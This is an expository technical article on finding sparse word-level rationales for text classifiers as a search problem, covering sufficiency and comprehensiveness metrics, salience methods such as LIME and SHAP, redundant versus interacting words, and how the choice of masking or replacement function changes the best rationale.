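# Sparse rationales for text classifiers as a combinatorial search problem

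## Text classifiers, tokens and rationales

A text classifier is a program that assigns text to one class from a fixed list. It might sort film reviews into positive and negative, or news stories by topic. Most classifiers today are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers set during training, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a particular review was classified as negative. A rationale is a modest kind of explanation that consists of a few words from the review, offered as the basis for the prediction. Finding a good rationale is a search problem in which we choose k of the text's n words so that the classifier stays confident in its prediction when it receives only those words, or loses confidence when it receives only the remaining words.

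### What a classifier outputs

For each text, a classifier computes one probability per class, and the probabilities add up to 1. A film review might get 0.92 for negative and 0.08 for positive. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability serves as its confidence. Rationales depend on how the confidence changes when words are removed, not on whether predictions with a confidence of 0.92 are right 92 times in 100.

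Some classifiers are encoders such as BERT, fairly small networks that turn a text into a list of numbers. Engineers fine-tune them for a task by training them further on labelled examples. Others are large language models, which need no further training because the user writes a prompt that lists the classes and asks for one of them. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared three encoders of the BERT family with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer language models have since surpassed. On SST-2, a collection of short extracts from film reviews, BERT and Claude tied at 94.4 out of 100 on macro F1, a measure of accuracy that weights the classes equally, though Claude needed worked examples in its prompt to reach that score. On the longer IMDB reviews, Claude beat the best encoder by 96.5 to 94.8.

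Two other differences matter more for finding rationales. Encoders expose their class probabilities, whereas commercial interfaces to language models typically return only a label, or a stand-in for a probability that varies by provider. Encoders are also cheaper to run. Valdes Gonzalez estimated that a million SST-2 requests would cost about $8 with BERT and $192 with GPT-4o. A search for one rationale can easily take a thousand runs of the classifier, which at those prices would cost less than a cent with BERT and about 19 cents with GPT-4o.

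### Tokens

Before a classifier can process a text, a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It usually keeps common words whole and splits rare ones. *Tokenizers*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of "unforeseen", which becomes "un", "fore" and "seen". One widespread method is byte-pair encoding, which the University of Washington's *Tokenization* lecture slides describe. It starts from single characters, joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the desired size.

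Below, n is the number of tokens that a method may hide, which can be smaller than the number the classifier reads. For example, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, used some datasets in which each input is a question and a document. They hid only document tokens, because the question defines the classifier's task.

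### A rationale in three notations

*Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) includes this one-line film review from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank: "an intermittently pleasing but mostly routine effort". Its label in the dataset is negative. Suppose the tokeniser leaves every word whole, so n = 7. Suppose also that the classifier predicts negative and the proposed rationale is "mostly" and "routine".

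| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | an | intermittently | pleasing | but | mostly | routine | effort |
| Mask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The rationale can be written as a list of words, "mostly, routine", as a vector of zeros and ones called a mask, (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0), or as a set of positions, S = {5, 6}. All three carry the same information, except that the list is ambiguous when a word occurs twice in the text. A k-sparse rationale contains exactly k tokens, so this one is 2-sparse. The number k is called the budget.

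Comparing candidates requires running the classifier on part of the text. For any set T of tokens, the value function v(T) is the classifier's confidence in its original prediction when only the tokens in T are visible and a replacement function has put something uninformative, such as a blank marker, in every other position. If removing "mostly routine" switches the prediction from negative to positive, v(T) is still the probability of negative.

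Suppose v is 0.92 for the whole review, 0.88 for {5, 6} alone and 0.30 for the other five tokens. Keeping only the rationale {5, 6} then lowers confidence by 0.04, which is its sufficiency (lower is better). Hiding the rationale lowers confidence by 0.62, which is its comprehensiveness (higher is better).

Each value of v has to be computed with a forward pass, which is one run of the classifier on one input, so forward passes are the natural unit for measuring how much computation a search uses. Some methods also need backward passes, which work through the network in reverse to find how the output responds to small changes in the input. Hase and colleagues counted both kinds together and typically allowed each method 1,000 passes per explanation.

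### Why so few words

Without a budget on the number of words, the whole text is a sufficient rationale because nothing has been removed, but it doesn't explain the prediction. A budget also makes the explanation easier to read. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that nobody can take in a prediction to which hundreds or thousands of features contribute, even when every weight is shown, and they limit their own explanations to K words. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, acknowledge that they assume a short selection is interpretable. The assumption is reasonable, but a short rationale may leave out words that contributed to the prediction.

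Researchers often set the budget as a percentage of n, so the number of tokens it allows depends heavily on the length of the text. In the *ERASER* benchmark (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), film reviews average 774 tokens, so a 5% budget allows 39 tokens, about a short paragraph. Sentence pairs in the same benchmark average 16 tokens, so 5% allows one token after rounding up.

### What a rationale is evidence of

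A rationale shows which words a classifier's prediction depended on, and those words may be poor evidence for the label. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the messages held back for testing. When they explained one of its predictions, the important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Although the word is worthless as evidence that a message is about atheism, its presence in the rationale shows a developer what to repair in the classifier.

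DeYoung and colleagues call a rationale plausible if people agree with it, and faithful if it consists of the inputs the model relied on most. The value function concerns only faithfulness, because it uses no human judgement.

### Scoring tokens or searching subsets

There are two ways to find a k-sparse rationale. One is to give every token a salience score, a number for its importance, and take the k tokens with the highest scores. The other is to compute v for as many whole subsets of tokens as the budget of forward passes allows and keep the best subset.

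Ranking tokens by score gives a rationale for every k at once, but the top three tokens then always include the top two, and the best set of three need not contain the best set of two. Scoring tokens individually can also miss words that matter jointly. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, give the example "This movie is great, superb and beautiful." If any one of the adjectives is removed, the other two still support the prediction, so a method that removes words one at a time will rate all three as unimportant. A search that tries removing all three together can detect their joint effect.

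Zhou and Shah ask why researchers who accept a metric as the measure of an explanation's quality design scores on some other principle and then check how well these do on the metric, when they could search for the explanation with the best value. One could object that the search is too hard, or that a rationale made to fit one metric may be good for nothing else. Neither objection is obviously right, and experiments can test both.

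### Four scoring methods

The scoring methods deserve a short description, since they are the competition that any search has to beat.

Occlusion is the simplest way to score tokens. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded how the probability of the correct class changed. The probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. For text, a token's score is how much the classifier's confidence drops when only that token is hidden. Scoring every token in a text of n tokens takes n + 1 forward passes.

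LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, hides many random selections of words and records the classifier's output each time. It then fits a linear model that adds up one weight for each visible word, giving more influence to samples that resemble the original text. Each word's fitted weight is its score. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the original text, there may be no faithful explanation of this form.

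Integrated gradients needs access to the inside of the network, which represents each token as a vector of numbers. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) start from a baseline in which all these numbers are zero and move in small steps along a straight line to the real input. At each step they compute the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each number. They average the gradients along the path, multiply each average by the total change in its number, and add up the results within each token's vector to get that token's score. Between 20 and 300 steps are usually enough. The scores sum to the difference between the output for the text and the output for the baseline.

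SHAP scores tokens using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. If tokens are revealed one at a time, a token's score is the change in v when it appears, averaged over all possible orders. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write this as a weighted average of v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) over every set T that lacks token i, with weight |T|!(n − |T| − 1)!/n!. They prove that no other additive scores satisfy three conditions they consider desirable, one of which is that the scores plus the value for the empty input equal the classifier's output. The exact calculation needs v for every subset, so in practice people estimate the scores by sampling, or by a linear regression like LIME's with different weights on the samples.

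### How the problem took shape

People marked rationales by hand before anyone extracted them from neural networks. DeYoung and colleagues trace the practice of training text classifiers with these markings to 2007 work by Zaidan and others. They also take the idea of a contrast example, a text with its rationale removed, from that work.

In 2016, Li and colleagues took a trained network and erased words one at a time to see which ones mattered. Removing "pleasing" from the review quoted earlier improved the network's prediction, a sign that the word had been misleading it. They then tried to find the smallest set of words whose removal changes the predicted label. Finding the exact answer requires checking all combinations of words, which they judged intractable for long texts. So they used reinforcement learning (trial and reward) to train a second model to choose which words to keep. The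 reward was 1/|D| if removing the set of words D changed the label and zero otherwise, so smaller sets received larger rewards. On hotel reviews averaging 120 words, the model learned to erase phrases about the aspect in question, such as the rooms or the service.

Lei and colleagues made selecting the rationale part of the classifier. One network selects words and another predicts from those words alone. The two train together, with penalties for selecting many words and for scattering them. For a beer's appearance, the selection might be "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". In their test on appearance, 96% of the selected words came from sentences that human annotators had assigned to that aspect. The figure was 81% when words were selected using attention, the weights that some networks place on tokens when combining them. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions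 with Differentiable Binary Variables*, later made it possible to set a target for the proportion of text selected.

An advantage of these designs is that the predictor cannot have used words it never received. But they do not help someone who wants to understand a classifier they already have. Later work such as *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) returns to classifiers that are already trained, and the search problem also concerns these.

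The many methods were difficult to compare because they were tested on different datasets. DeYoung and colleagues put seven datasets with human-marked rationales into one format and set standard definitions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, though they cautioned that these might not be the best measures. Their first results showed that one method's rationales could be more plausible but less faithful than another's. On film reviews, attention weights matched the human markings better than LIME's scores did (0.42 against 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement), but hiding the words that LIME ranked highest reduced the classifier's confidence more than hiding those with the highest attention weights (0.19 against 0.13).

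The remaining step was to optimise the metric directly. Hase and colleagues observed that if an explanation is a vector of zeros and ones with a limit on the number of ones, and the metric gives every such vector a score, then finding the best explanation is a binary optimisation problem, for which many search algorithms exist. They knew of only a few earlier attempts to search for explanations. They introduced four search methods and compared them with existing methods, including LIME and integrated gradients. Only one method, one of their four, consistently did better than trying subsets at random.

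## Sufficiency and comprehensiveness as search objectives

Write N for the set of all n tokens that a method may hide, and N∖S for the tokens outside a rationale S. The two metrics that DeYoung and colleagues standardised are then

sufficiency(S) = v(N) − v(S)

comprehensiveness(S) = v(N) − v(N∖S)

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness each measure a drop in confidence relative to the whole text. A good rationale has low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness. The name "sufficiency" can confuse newcomers, since a high score means the rationale is insufficient. Because v is a probability, both scores lie between v(N) − 1 and v(N), and either can be negative.

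A list of words doesn't specify which of the two tests it should pass. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out that a reader can take a rationale to mean either that the prediction depends on these words or that these words are enough to support it. For the same rationale, one of these claims can be true and the other false.

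### One value function at two levels

The term v(N) is the same for every candidate, so a search can ignore it. Optimizing sufficiency then means finding the set S of size k with the highest v(S). Optimizing comprehensiveness means finding the set T of size n − k with the lowest v(T), and the rationale is the complement of T.

The subsets of N can be grouped into layers by size. The sufficiency search looks for the highest value in layer k, and the comprehensiveness search looks for the lowest value in layer n − k. In a sentence of 20 tokens with k = 2, each layer holds 190 sets, but the classifier receives two tokens at a time in the first layer and 18 in the second. Its behaviour on these two kinds of input need not match. The layers coincide only when k is half of n, and then the same forward passes serve both searches.

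The definitions imply that sufficiency(S) = comprehensiveness(N∖S), since both measure the confidence lost when everything outside the rationale S is hidden.

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) puts 26 explanation methods into a common notation. Both searches appear among them, with three ways of limiting the size of the set. Some methods fix the size k. Others look for the smallest set whose value reaches a threshold, which amounts to solving the fixed-size problem for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the best value is high enough. A third group subtracts a penalty λ for every token and leaves the size open. A penalty is convenient but can't replace a fixed size. Suppose no single word gains anything over a blank text, while the right two words together gain 0.7. A one-word rationale then incurs the penalty without any gain, so as λ falls below 0.35 the best rationale jumps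 from no words to two, and no value of λ produces a one-word rationale.

### Several budgets at once

Any single k is somewhat arbitrary, so researchers usually average over several. DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens. Hase and colleagues keep 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens for sufficiency and hide the same shares for comprehensiveness. In a 40-token text, this gives rationales of 2, 4, 8 and 20 tokens.

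Hase and colleagues allow a separate rationale at each budget, so optimizing the average splits into four independent search problems. A ranking of tokens has less freedom, because its top two must include its top one. Suppose a classifier reads three words, and v is 0.4 if word 1 is visible, plus 0.6 if words 2 and 3 are both visible. The best single word to keep is word 1 (sufficiency 0.6, where lower is better), and the best pair is {2, 3} (sufficiency 0.4), for an average of 0.5. No ranking can put word 1 first and also have {2, 3} as its top two, so the best average a ranking can achieve is 0.6. Salience scores produce a ranking, so they are at a disadvantage when compared with rationales chosen separately at each budget, however well they measure the importance of each word.

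The objective that Hase and colleagues print has the wrong sign. It asks for the rationales that maximise average sufficiency, and their text prescribes a minimum for comprehensiveness, although by their own definitions low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness are good. Their results follow the definitions, so the slip is only in the notation. The correct statement is

for sufficiency, minimise the average of v(N) − v(Sᵢ) over the budgets

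for comprehensiveness, maximise the average of v(N) − v(N∖Sᵢ) over the budgets

with one set Sᵢ per budget. A reader of their paper should also know that their vector of zeros and ones marks the tokens that stay visible under both metrics. For comprehensiveness it is therefore mostly ones, and the rationale is the zeros. Finally, their formula lets a sufficiency rationale use fewer tokens than the budget, whereas their searches looked only at sets of the full size. The two versions can have different answers only if adding a token can lower v.

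Zhou and Shah average over every size from 0 to n, so the identity from the last section applies to whole rankings, and the sufficiency of a ranking equals the comprehensiveness of the reversed ranking. Reversing a random ranking gives another random ranking, so the two averages for their random baseline should agree, and they nearly do, at 0.212 for sufficiency and 0.218 for comprehensiveness. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) further conclude in *Normalized AOPC* that the best possible sufficiency for a text is also the worst possible comprehensiveness.

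### When sorting is enough

An additive classifier gives each token i a fixed weight aᵢ, so its output when only the tokens in T are visible is v(T) = b + the sum of aᵢ over T. Hiding the rationale S lowers the output by the sum of the weights inside S (comprehensiveness), and keeping only S lowers it by the sum of the weights outside S (sufficiency). The two scores add up to the sum of all the weights, which doesn't depend on S, so any change to S that raises comprehensiveness lowers sufficiency by the same amount. Since higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better, the k tokens with the largest weights are the best rationale of size k on both scores.

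Edin and colleagues give two such classifiers for a four-word input. With weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, the best pair is {2, 4}, with sufficiency 0.3 and comprehensiveness 0.7. With weights 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the best pair is {3, 4}, with sufficiency 0.1 and comprehensiveness 0.9. Both pairs are optimal, but the second looks far better because its classifier relies on fewer words. Edin and colleagues normalise the scores to address this problem.

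Sorting also works for logistic regression on word counts, a common text classifier that adds up weights and passes the total through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. Since the curve always rises, the set with the largest total also has the highest probability, so the top k words by weight still solve both problems. The two scores no longer add up to a constant, but this does not affect the search. The objectives can select different words only if the effect of one word depends in some stronger way on which others are present.

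### Two classifiers that split the objectives

Edin and colleagues supply the simplest cases. Their inputs again have four words, and xᵢ is 1 if word i is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The "or" classifier computes 0.7(x₁ or x₂) + 0.3(x₃ or x₄), so one visible word from a pair earns that pair's full amount. The "and" classifier computes 0.7(x₁ and x₂) + 0.3(x₃ and x₄), so a pair earns nothing unless both its words are visible. Both output 1 for the whole input and 0 for a blank one. Treating the output as the confidence v gives these scores for every rationale of one or two words:

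| Rationale | "Or": sufficiency | "Or": comprehensiveness | "And": sufficiency | "And": comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} or {2} | 0.3 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| {3} or {4} | 0.7 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| {1, 2} | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| {3, 4} | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| one word from each pair, such as {1, 3} | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

When k = 1, keeping word 1 or word 2 is best for sufficiency under "or", but all four words tie on comprehensiveness, because hiding any one word still leaves word 1 or word 2 in place. Under "and", all four words tie on sufficiency, because no word is enough by itself, but words 1 and 2 score highest on comprehensiveness.

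At k = 2 the objectives select different sets. With the "or" classifier, the best rationale for sufficiency is {1, 3}. Keeping only these words loses nothing, since they include one from each pair. Hiding them also loses nothing, so this rationale is the worst for comprehensiveness. The best for comprehensiveness is {1, 2}, the valuable pair, and hiding both words loses 0.7. With the "and" classifier, {1, 2} is best for sufficiency, with a loss of 0.3, and {1, 3} is best for comprehensiveness, since hiding it breaks both pairs and loses the full 1.0.

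The loss at the best rationale also differs between "or" and "and". Edin and colleagues searched all orderings of the words and averaged over rationale sizes. The best achievable sufficiency was 0.325 for "or" and 0.65 for "and", and the best comprehensiveness was 0.6 for "or" and 0.925 for "and". Redundant words, as in "or", make it easy to find a sufficient rationale and hard to find a comprehensive one, while words that depend on each other, as in "and", have the opposite effect.

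How far the two objectives diverge on a given rationale has an exact expression. Define J(S) = v(N) − v(S) − v(N∖S) + v(∅), where v(∅) is the confidence with every token hidden. Then

sufficiency(S) + comprehensiveness(S) = v(N) − v(∅) + J(S).

J is zero for an additive classifier. It is positive when the rationale and the remaining words support the prediction only in combination, and negative when each can support it alone. For {1, 3} it is −1 under "or" and +1 under "and". For {1, 2} it is 0 under both, because no pair is split between the rationale and the remaining words. A developer who has both scores for a rationale needs only one more forward pass, with every word hidden, to learn which kind of relation predominates.

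Such conflicts can also arise without tidy pairs. Shanklin and colleagues constructed a less regular score on four features that never falls when a feature is added. With the score rescaled to a maximum of 1, keeping only {2, 3} lowers it by 0.65 and keeping only {3, 4} lowers it by 0.70, so {2, 3} is the more sufficient rationale. Hiding {2, 3} lowers it by 0.75 and hiding {3, 4} lowers it by 0.95, so {3, 4} is the more comprehensive one. They conclude that the choice between metrics should be justified by how the explanation will be used, because the metrics are not better and worse measures of the same quantity. That seems right for text classifiers. A developer who wants to stop a classifier from relying on a spurious phrase has to find every redundant copy of it, whereas a reader who asks why a review was classified as positive may be satisfied with one.

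### Redundant words and words that need each other

Both patterns occur in ordinary English. Suppose a review says "Great, superb acting and a witty, funny script", and the "or" classifier gives 0.7 for praise of the acting, 0.3 for praise of the script, and nothing extra for repetition. The best two words to keep are "great" and "witty", because they cover both topics. The best two to hide are "great" and "superb", because hiding them removes all praise of the acting.

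Suppose the review says "The acting is not bad and the script is never dull." If each phrase counts only when it is complete, this is the "and" classifier. The best two words to keep are "not bad". One of the best pairs to hide is "not" and "never", because hiding them removes all the support for the prediction, but these two words make no sense as an explanation on their own.

*Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (Li and Zhang, 2023) uses the same distinction. In "I think this movie is boring and disappointing", either adjective is enough for a negative effect, which disappears only when both are hidden. In "sit down and take it easy", "take", "it" and "easy" together mean "calm down", and hiding any of the three removes that meaning.

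Real negation is more complicated than the "and" classifier. Suppose the whole text is "not bad", the prediction is positive with confidence 0.85, and a blank text gets 0.5. The word "not" alone might also get 0.5, but "bad" alone might get 0.05, because it is evidence for the other class. Adding "bad" to a blank text lowers the confidence by 0.45, but adding it to "not" raises the confidence by 0.35. The effect of "bad" therefore has no fixed sign or size, and v is not monotone (a monotone function never falls when a token is added). Hiding "not" lowers the confidence by 0.80, while blanking the whole phrase lowers it by only 0.35, because hiding "not" leaves "bad" on its own.

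Hate speech detection shows why the distinction matters in practice. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, consider the sentence "I hate women". For a perfect classifier, "women" should have high necessity, a term they note is close to comprehensiveness, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech. It should have low sufficiency in the everyday sense, because mentioning women is not hateful. (Their sufficiency score is higher for words that do more to secure the prediction, the opposite sign convention to the one above.)

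One method scores each word for necessity and sufficiency instead of searching for a set of words. The necessity score comes from replacing groups of words that include the target word and measuring how much the prediction changes. The sufficiency score comes from replacing groups that exclude it and measuring how well the prediction holds. The two scores help identify different kinds of false positives. If an identity term is too sufficient, the classifier tends to flag harmless sentences such as "I live with two women". If it is not necessary enough, the classifier is liable to treat abuse of cauliflower or cocktails as hate speech. A single importance score for "women" would not distinguish these faults.

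### Turning "or" into "and"

The mirror pattern in the table is no accident. Define a new function

w(S) = v(N) − v(N∖S).

This is comprehensiveness, treated as a function of a set of words. The most comprehensive rationale of size k maximises w over sets of that size, and the most sufficient one maximises v over the same sets. An algorithm for one problem therefore solves the other if its user swaps the function. After a single forward pass to compute v(N), each value of w takes one forward pass, the same as each value of v.

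To see what the swap does to the "or" classifier, ask when hiding S loses the 0.7 from the first pair. The remaining words still earn it if they include word 1 or word 2. They fail to earn it only if S contains both. The same holds for the second pair, so

w(S) = 0.7(x₁ and x₂) + 0.3(x₃ and x₄),

where xᵢ now records whether word i belongs to S. The dual of the "or" classifier is the "and" classifier. Applying the swap a second time gives v(S) − v(∅), which is the original function again up to a constant. That is why each comprehensiveness score for "or" in the table equals 1 minus the sufficiency score for "and" in the same row, and the other way round. The swap also turns diminishing returns from added words into increasing returns, which matters for the guarantees of greedy search.

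Li and Zhang's formulas have the same structure. They measure an "and" effect for a pair of words as v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅), the part of the pair's value that neither word has alone. Replacing v with w gives their formula for an "or" effect. For the first pair of the "or" classifier, this formula gives the correct value, w({1, 2}) − w({1}) − w({2}) + w(∅) = 0.7 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0.7.

Applying the "and" formula directly to v gives −0.7 for that pair, so the pair can also be described as two words that each add 0.7, with 0.7 subtracted when both appear. Li and Zhang prove that either kind of effect alone is enough to reproduce the classifier's output on every partly hidden version of a text. They choose the mixture of "and" and "or" effects with the smallest total size. The two kinds of effect are therefore convenient ways to describe a value function, and the classifier may have no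 component that corresponds to either.

The duality has a logical version. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) calls a set of inputs a sufficient reason if fixing them guarantees the predicted label whatever the other inputs are, and a contrastive reason if changing them can alter the label. A set is therefore a sufficient reason exactly when its complement is not a contrastive reason. In the probabilistic version, v(T) is the probability that the label stays the same when the inputs in T are fixed and the rest are drawn at random. The corresponding value for a contrastive reason S is the probability that the label changes when only the inputs in S vary, which is 1 − v(N∖S), or w(S), because v(N) = 1 here. Bassan and colleagues fix a threshold for the value and look for the smallest set that reaches it, instead of fixing the size and looking for the best value.

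### Sufficiency below zero

Sufficiency is often negative, which means that v(S) is greater than v(N) and the classifier is more confident on the rationale alone than on the whole text. In the results of DeYoung and colleagues, LIME's rationales had an average sufficiency of −0.154 on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages. With ordinarily trained classifiers, the best search method of Hase and colleagues had a negative average on all five datasets in their main results, from −1.2 percentage points on BoolQ to −20.8 on Evidence Inference, which uses reports of medical trials. When the classifiers were also trained on partly hidden texts, the average stayed negative on four of the datasets but was +14.2 points on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs.

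Negative sufficiency usually results from evidence against the prediction. In the review from the first section, "an intermittently pleasing but mostly routine effort", the word "pleasing" counts against the label negative. A rationale that omits it can raise the confidence from 0.92 to, say, 0.96, for a sufficiency of −0.04. The lowest possible score here is −0.08, because no probability exceeds 1. The same limit applies to averages, so the −20.8 points on Evidence Inference imply that the average confidence on the full texts was at most about 79%. Blanking out text may also affect confidence in itself, depending on how a method hides the words.

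It is debatable whether a negative score is a merit. Taken literally, the metric treats −0.04 as better than 0, so a search will drop counter-evidence and favour the most one-sided selection it can find. This is reasonable if the rationale is meant to show the support for the prediction, but misleading if the reader expects to learn why the classifier was only 79% confident, because the search has left out the evidence that lowered its confidence. Using the absolute difference between v(S) and v(N) would favour rationales that reproduce the original confidence.

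Counter-evidence can inflate comprehensiveness as well. In the earlier example, hiding "mostly routine" reduced confidence in the negative label from 0.92 to 0.30. If blank text gets 0.5, 0.20 of that 0.62 drop comes from the remaining words pushing the classifier towards the positive label. A negative comprehensiveness score is harder to justify. DeYoung and colleagues call it counterintuitive because it means that hiding the supposed reasons for a prediction made the classifier more confident in it.

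### Can one rationale satisfy both?

The obvious compromise is to add the objectives. Covert and colleagues describe a method for images that maximises v(S) − γv(N∖S), with a penalty on the size of S, where a larger γ puts more weight on leaving little evidence outside S. With γ = 1 and a fixed budget, this is comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, the objective that Zhou and Shah used for text.

At k = 2, the equal-weight objective selects {1, 2} for both four-word classifiers, with a score of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, against 0 for {1, 3}. This pair is sensible, but replacing v by its dual w leaves the objective unchanged, because w(S) − w(N∖S) = v(S) − v(N∖S) for every S. The equal-weight objective therefore cannot distinguish redundant words from words that need each other, although the two separate scores can. Unequal weights also distinguish them, but require someone to choose γ. For γ below 3/7,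 the best pair under "or" switches to {1, 3}, while under "and" it remains {1, 2}.

On real sentences the conflict may often be mild. Zhou and Shah searched for the ranking with the best combined score on film-review sentences averaging 19 words, using a RoBERTa-based classifier. Their ranking scored 0.740 on comprehensiveness and 0.020 on sufficiency, ahead of LIME's 0.682 and 0.033, and beat every scoring method in the comparison on both metrics. They took this as a sign that an explanation could be optimal for both at once. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the ranking is optimal for either metric, since a search aimed at one alone might still do better on it. Sufficiency also had little room to improve, because LIME was already within 0.033 of the original confidence on average.

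In *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, Bharti and colleagues (2024) ask how large a set must be to pass both tests. They call S ε-sufficient if v(S) is within ε of v(N), and ε-necessary if v(N∖S) is within ε of v(∅). Necessity differs from high comprehensiveness because hiding S must bring v close to its value for a blank text, so a set gains nothing by leaving "bad" behind to reverse the prediction. When every value of v lies between v(∅) and v(N), coming closer to necessity is the same as raising comprehensiveness.

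Their combined objective is α times the first distance plus 1 − α times the second. Since neither distance can be negative, a set whose combined score is ε must be within ε/α of sufficiency and ε/(1 − α) of necessity. With equal weights, a combined score of 0.1 means each distance is at most 0.2.

They also prove that an ε-sufficient set S and an ε-necessary set R must share at least one word if S stays ε-sufficient whatever words are added to it and ε is less than half the distance between v(N) and v(∅). If S and R had no word in common, all of S would remain visible when R was hidden. The confidence would then have to be within ε of v(N), because S is visible, and within ε of v(∅), because R is hidden. Those two ranges don't overlap, so S and R can't be disjoint.

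If R also remains necessary when words are added, the union of the two sets passes both tests. The sets share a word, so the union is smaller than the sum of their sizes. For the "or" classifier with ε = 0.3, the smallest sufficient set is {1}, the smallest necessary set is {1, 2}, and their union, {1, 2}, is both. Under "and", the smallest sufficient set has two words, the smallest necessary set has one, and {1, 2} again passes both tests. If the tolerance ε is 0, however, only the entire four-word text is both sufficient and necessary under either classifier. The theorem also assumes that adding words to a set that passes a test never makes it fail, which may not hold if one of the added words is "not".

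## What it means to hide a word from a classifier

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness both depend on v(T), which depends on the replacement function, the rule for what the classifier receives in place of each hidden token. A classifier has no built-in way to hide a word, so until someone chooses a replacement function, v is defined only for the whole text and the search has no objective to optimize.

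### Five replacement functions on one sentence

Hase and colleagues compared five replacement functions. The table shows them applied to the review "an intermittently pleasing but mostly routine effort", with "mostly routine" as the rationale and the other five words hidden. The symbol ■ stands for a mask token, a special token that replaces a word.

| Replacement | What the classifier receives | What the user must control |
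|---|---|---|
| Delete the token | mostly routine | The text |
| Insert a mask token | ■ ■ ■ ■ mostly routine ■ | The token sequence |
| Zero the embedding | Seven vectors, five of them all zeros | The network's input vectors |
| Block attention | All seven tokens, with five cut off from the rest | The network's attention weights |
| Average over proposed words | Several full texts, such as "a sometimes funny but mostly routine comedy" | The text, and a language model |

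Deleting words, as DeYoung and colleagues did in their benchmark, shortens the text and joins words that were apart. Deleting the words between "pleasing" and "effort" produces "pleasing effort", praise that the reviewer never wrote. According to *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), many implementations insert a fixed token instead, which keeps the length stable.

Replacing a word with a mask token keeps every visible word in its place. BERT and similar encoders are trained with this token during pretraining, the stage before fine-tuning in which they learn to predict masked words. But *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) points out that pretraining usually masks only 12 or 15% of the tokens, whereas a test of an explanation may mask nearly all of them. The paper adds that a network is likely to lose what it learned about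 the mask token during fine-tuning.

Setting a token's embedding (its vector inside the network) to zero removes the word's content but leaves a vector that matches no word in the vocabulary. Blocking attention leaves the text unchanged and gives hidden tokens zero weight whenever the network combines information across tokens. The visible tokens keep their original positions, which they would lose if the hidden tokens were deleted.

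The fifth option asks a language model what might have stood in the gaps, and averages:

v(T) = Σ p(x′ | T) f(x′)

The sum runs over complete texts x′ that agree with the original on T. Here p(x′ | T) is the language model's probability for that way of filling the gaps, and f(x′) is the classifier's confidence in its original prediction. There are far too many possible fillings to evaluate them all, so Hase and colleagues sampled ten for each value of v. At that rate, 1,000 classifier forward passes cover only 100 subsets, not counting the language model's computation.

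### A different replacement, a different best rationale

For the additive classifier of the previous section, deletion, mask tokens and zeroed embeddings all select the same k words, though they may give them different scores. If the replacement adds r to the score for "negative" wherever it appears, hiding a rationale of k words lowers that score by the sum of their weights minus kr. Since kr is the same for every candidate, the k words with the largest weights are selected whatever r is.

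Replacing a hidden word with a language model's predictions can give a different rationale from replacing it with a blank, because the predictions depend on the surrounding words. Suppose "routine" has weight 0.40, "mostly" has weight 0.10 and a blank has weight 0. With blanks, "routine" is the most comprehensive one-word rationale. If a language model instead fills the gap in "an intermittently pleasing but mostly ___ effort", it predicts "forgettable" or "dull" more often than "successful", because "pleasing but" suggests that something unfavourable follows. If the predictions have an average weight of 0.32, hiding "routine" lowers the score by only 0.08. Hiding "mostly" might bring in "rather" or "otherwise", with an average weight of 0, and lower the score by the full 0.10. The most comprehensive one-word rationale would then be "mostly".

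Both answers are correct, but the two replacement functions make different comparisons. The first compares "routine" with no word at all, and the second compares it with what a reader would have guessed anyway. A developer looking for the words that determine a classifier's output probably wants the first comparison, since the output can depend entirely on a predictable word.

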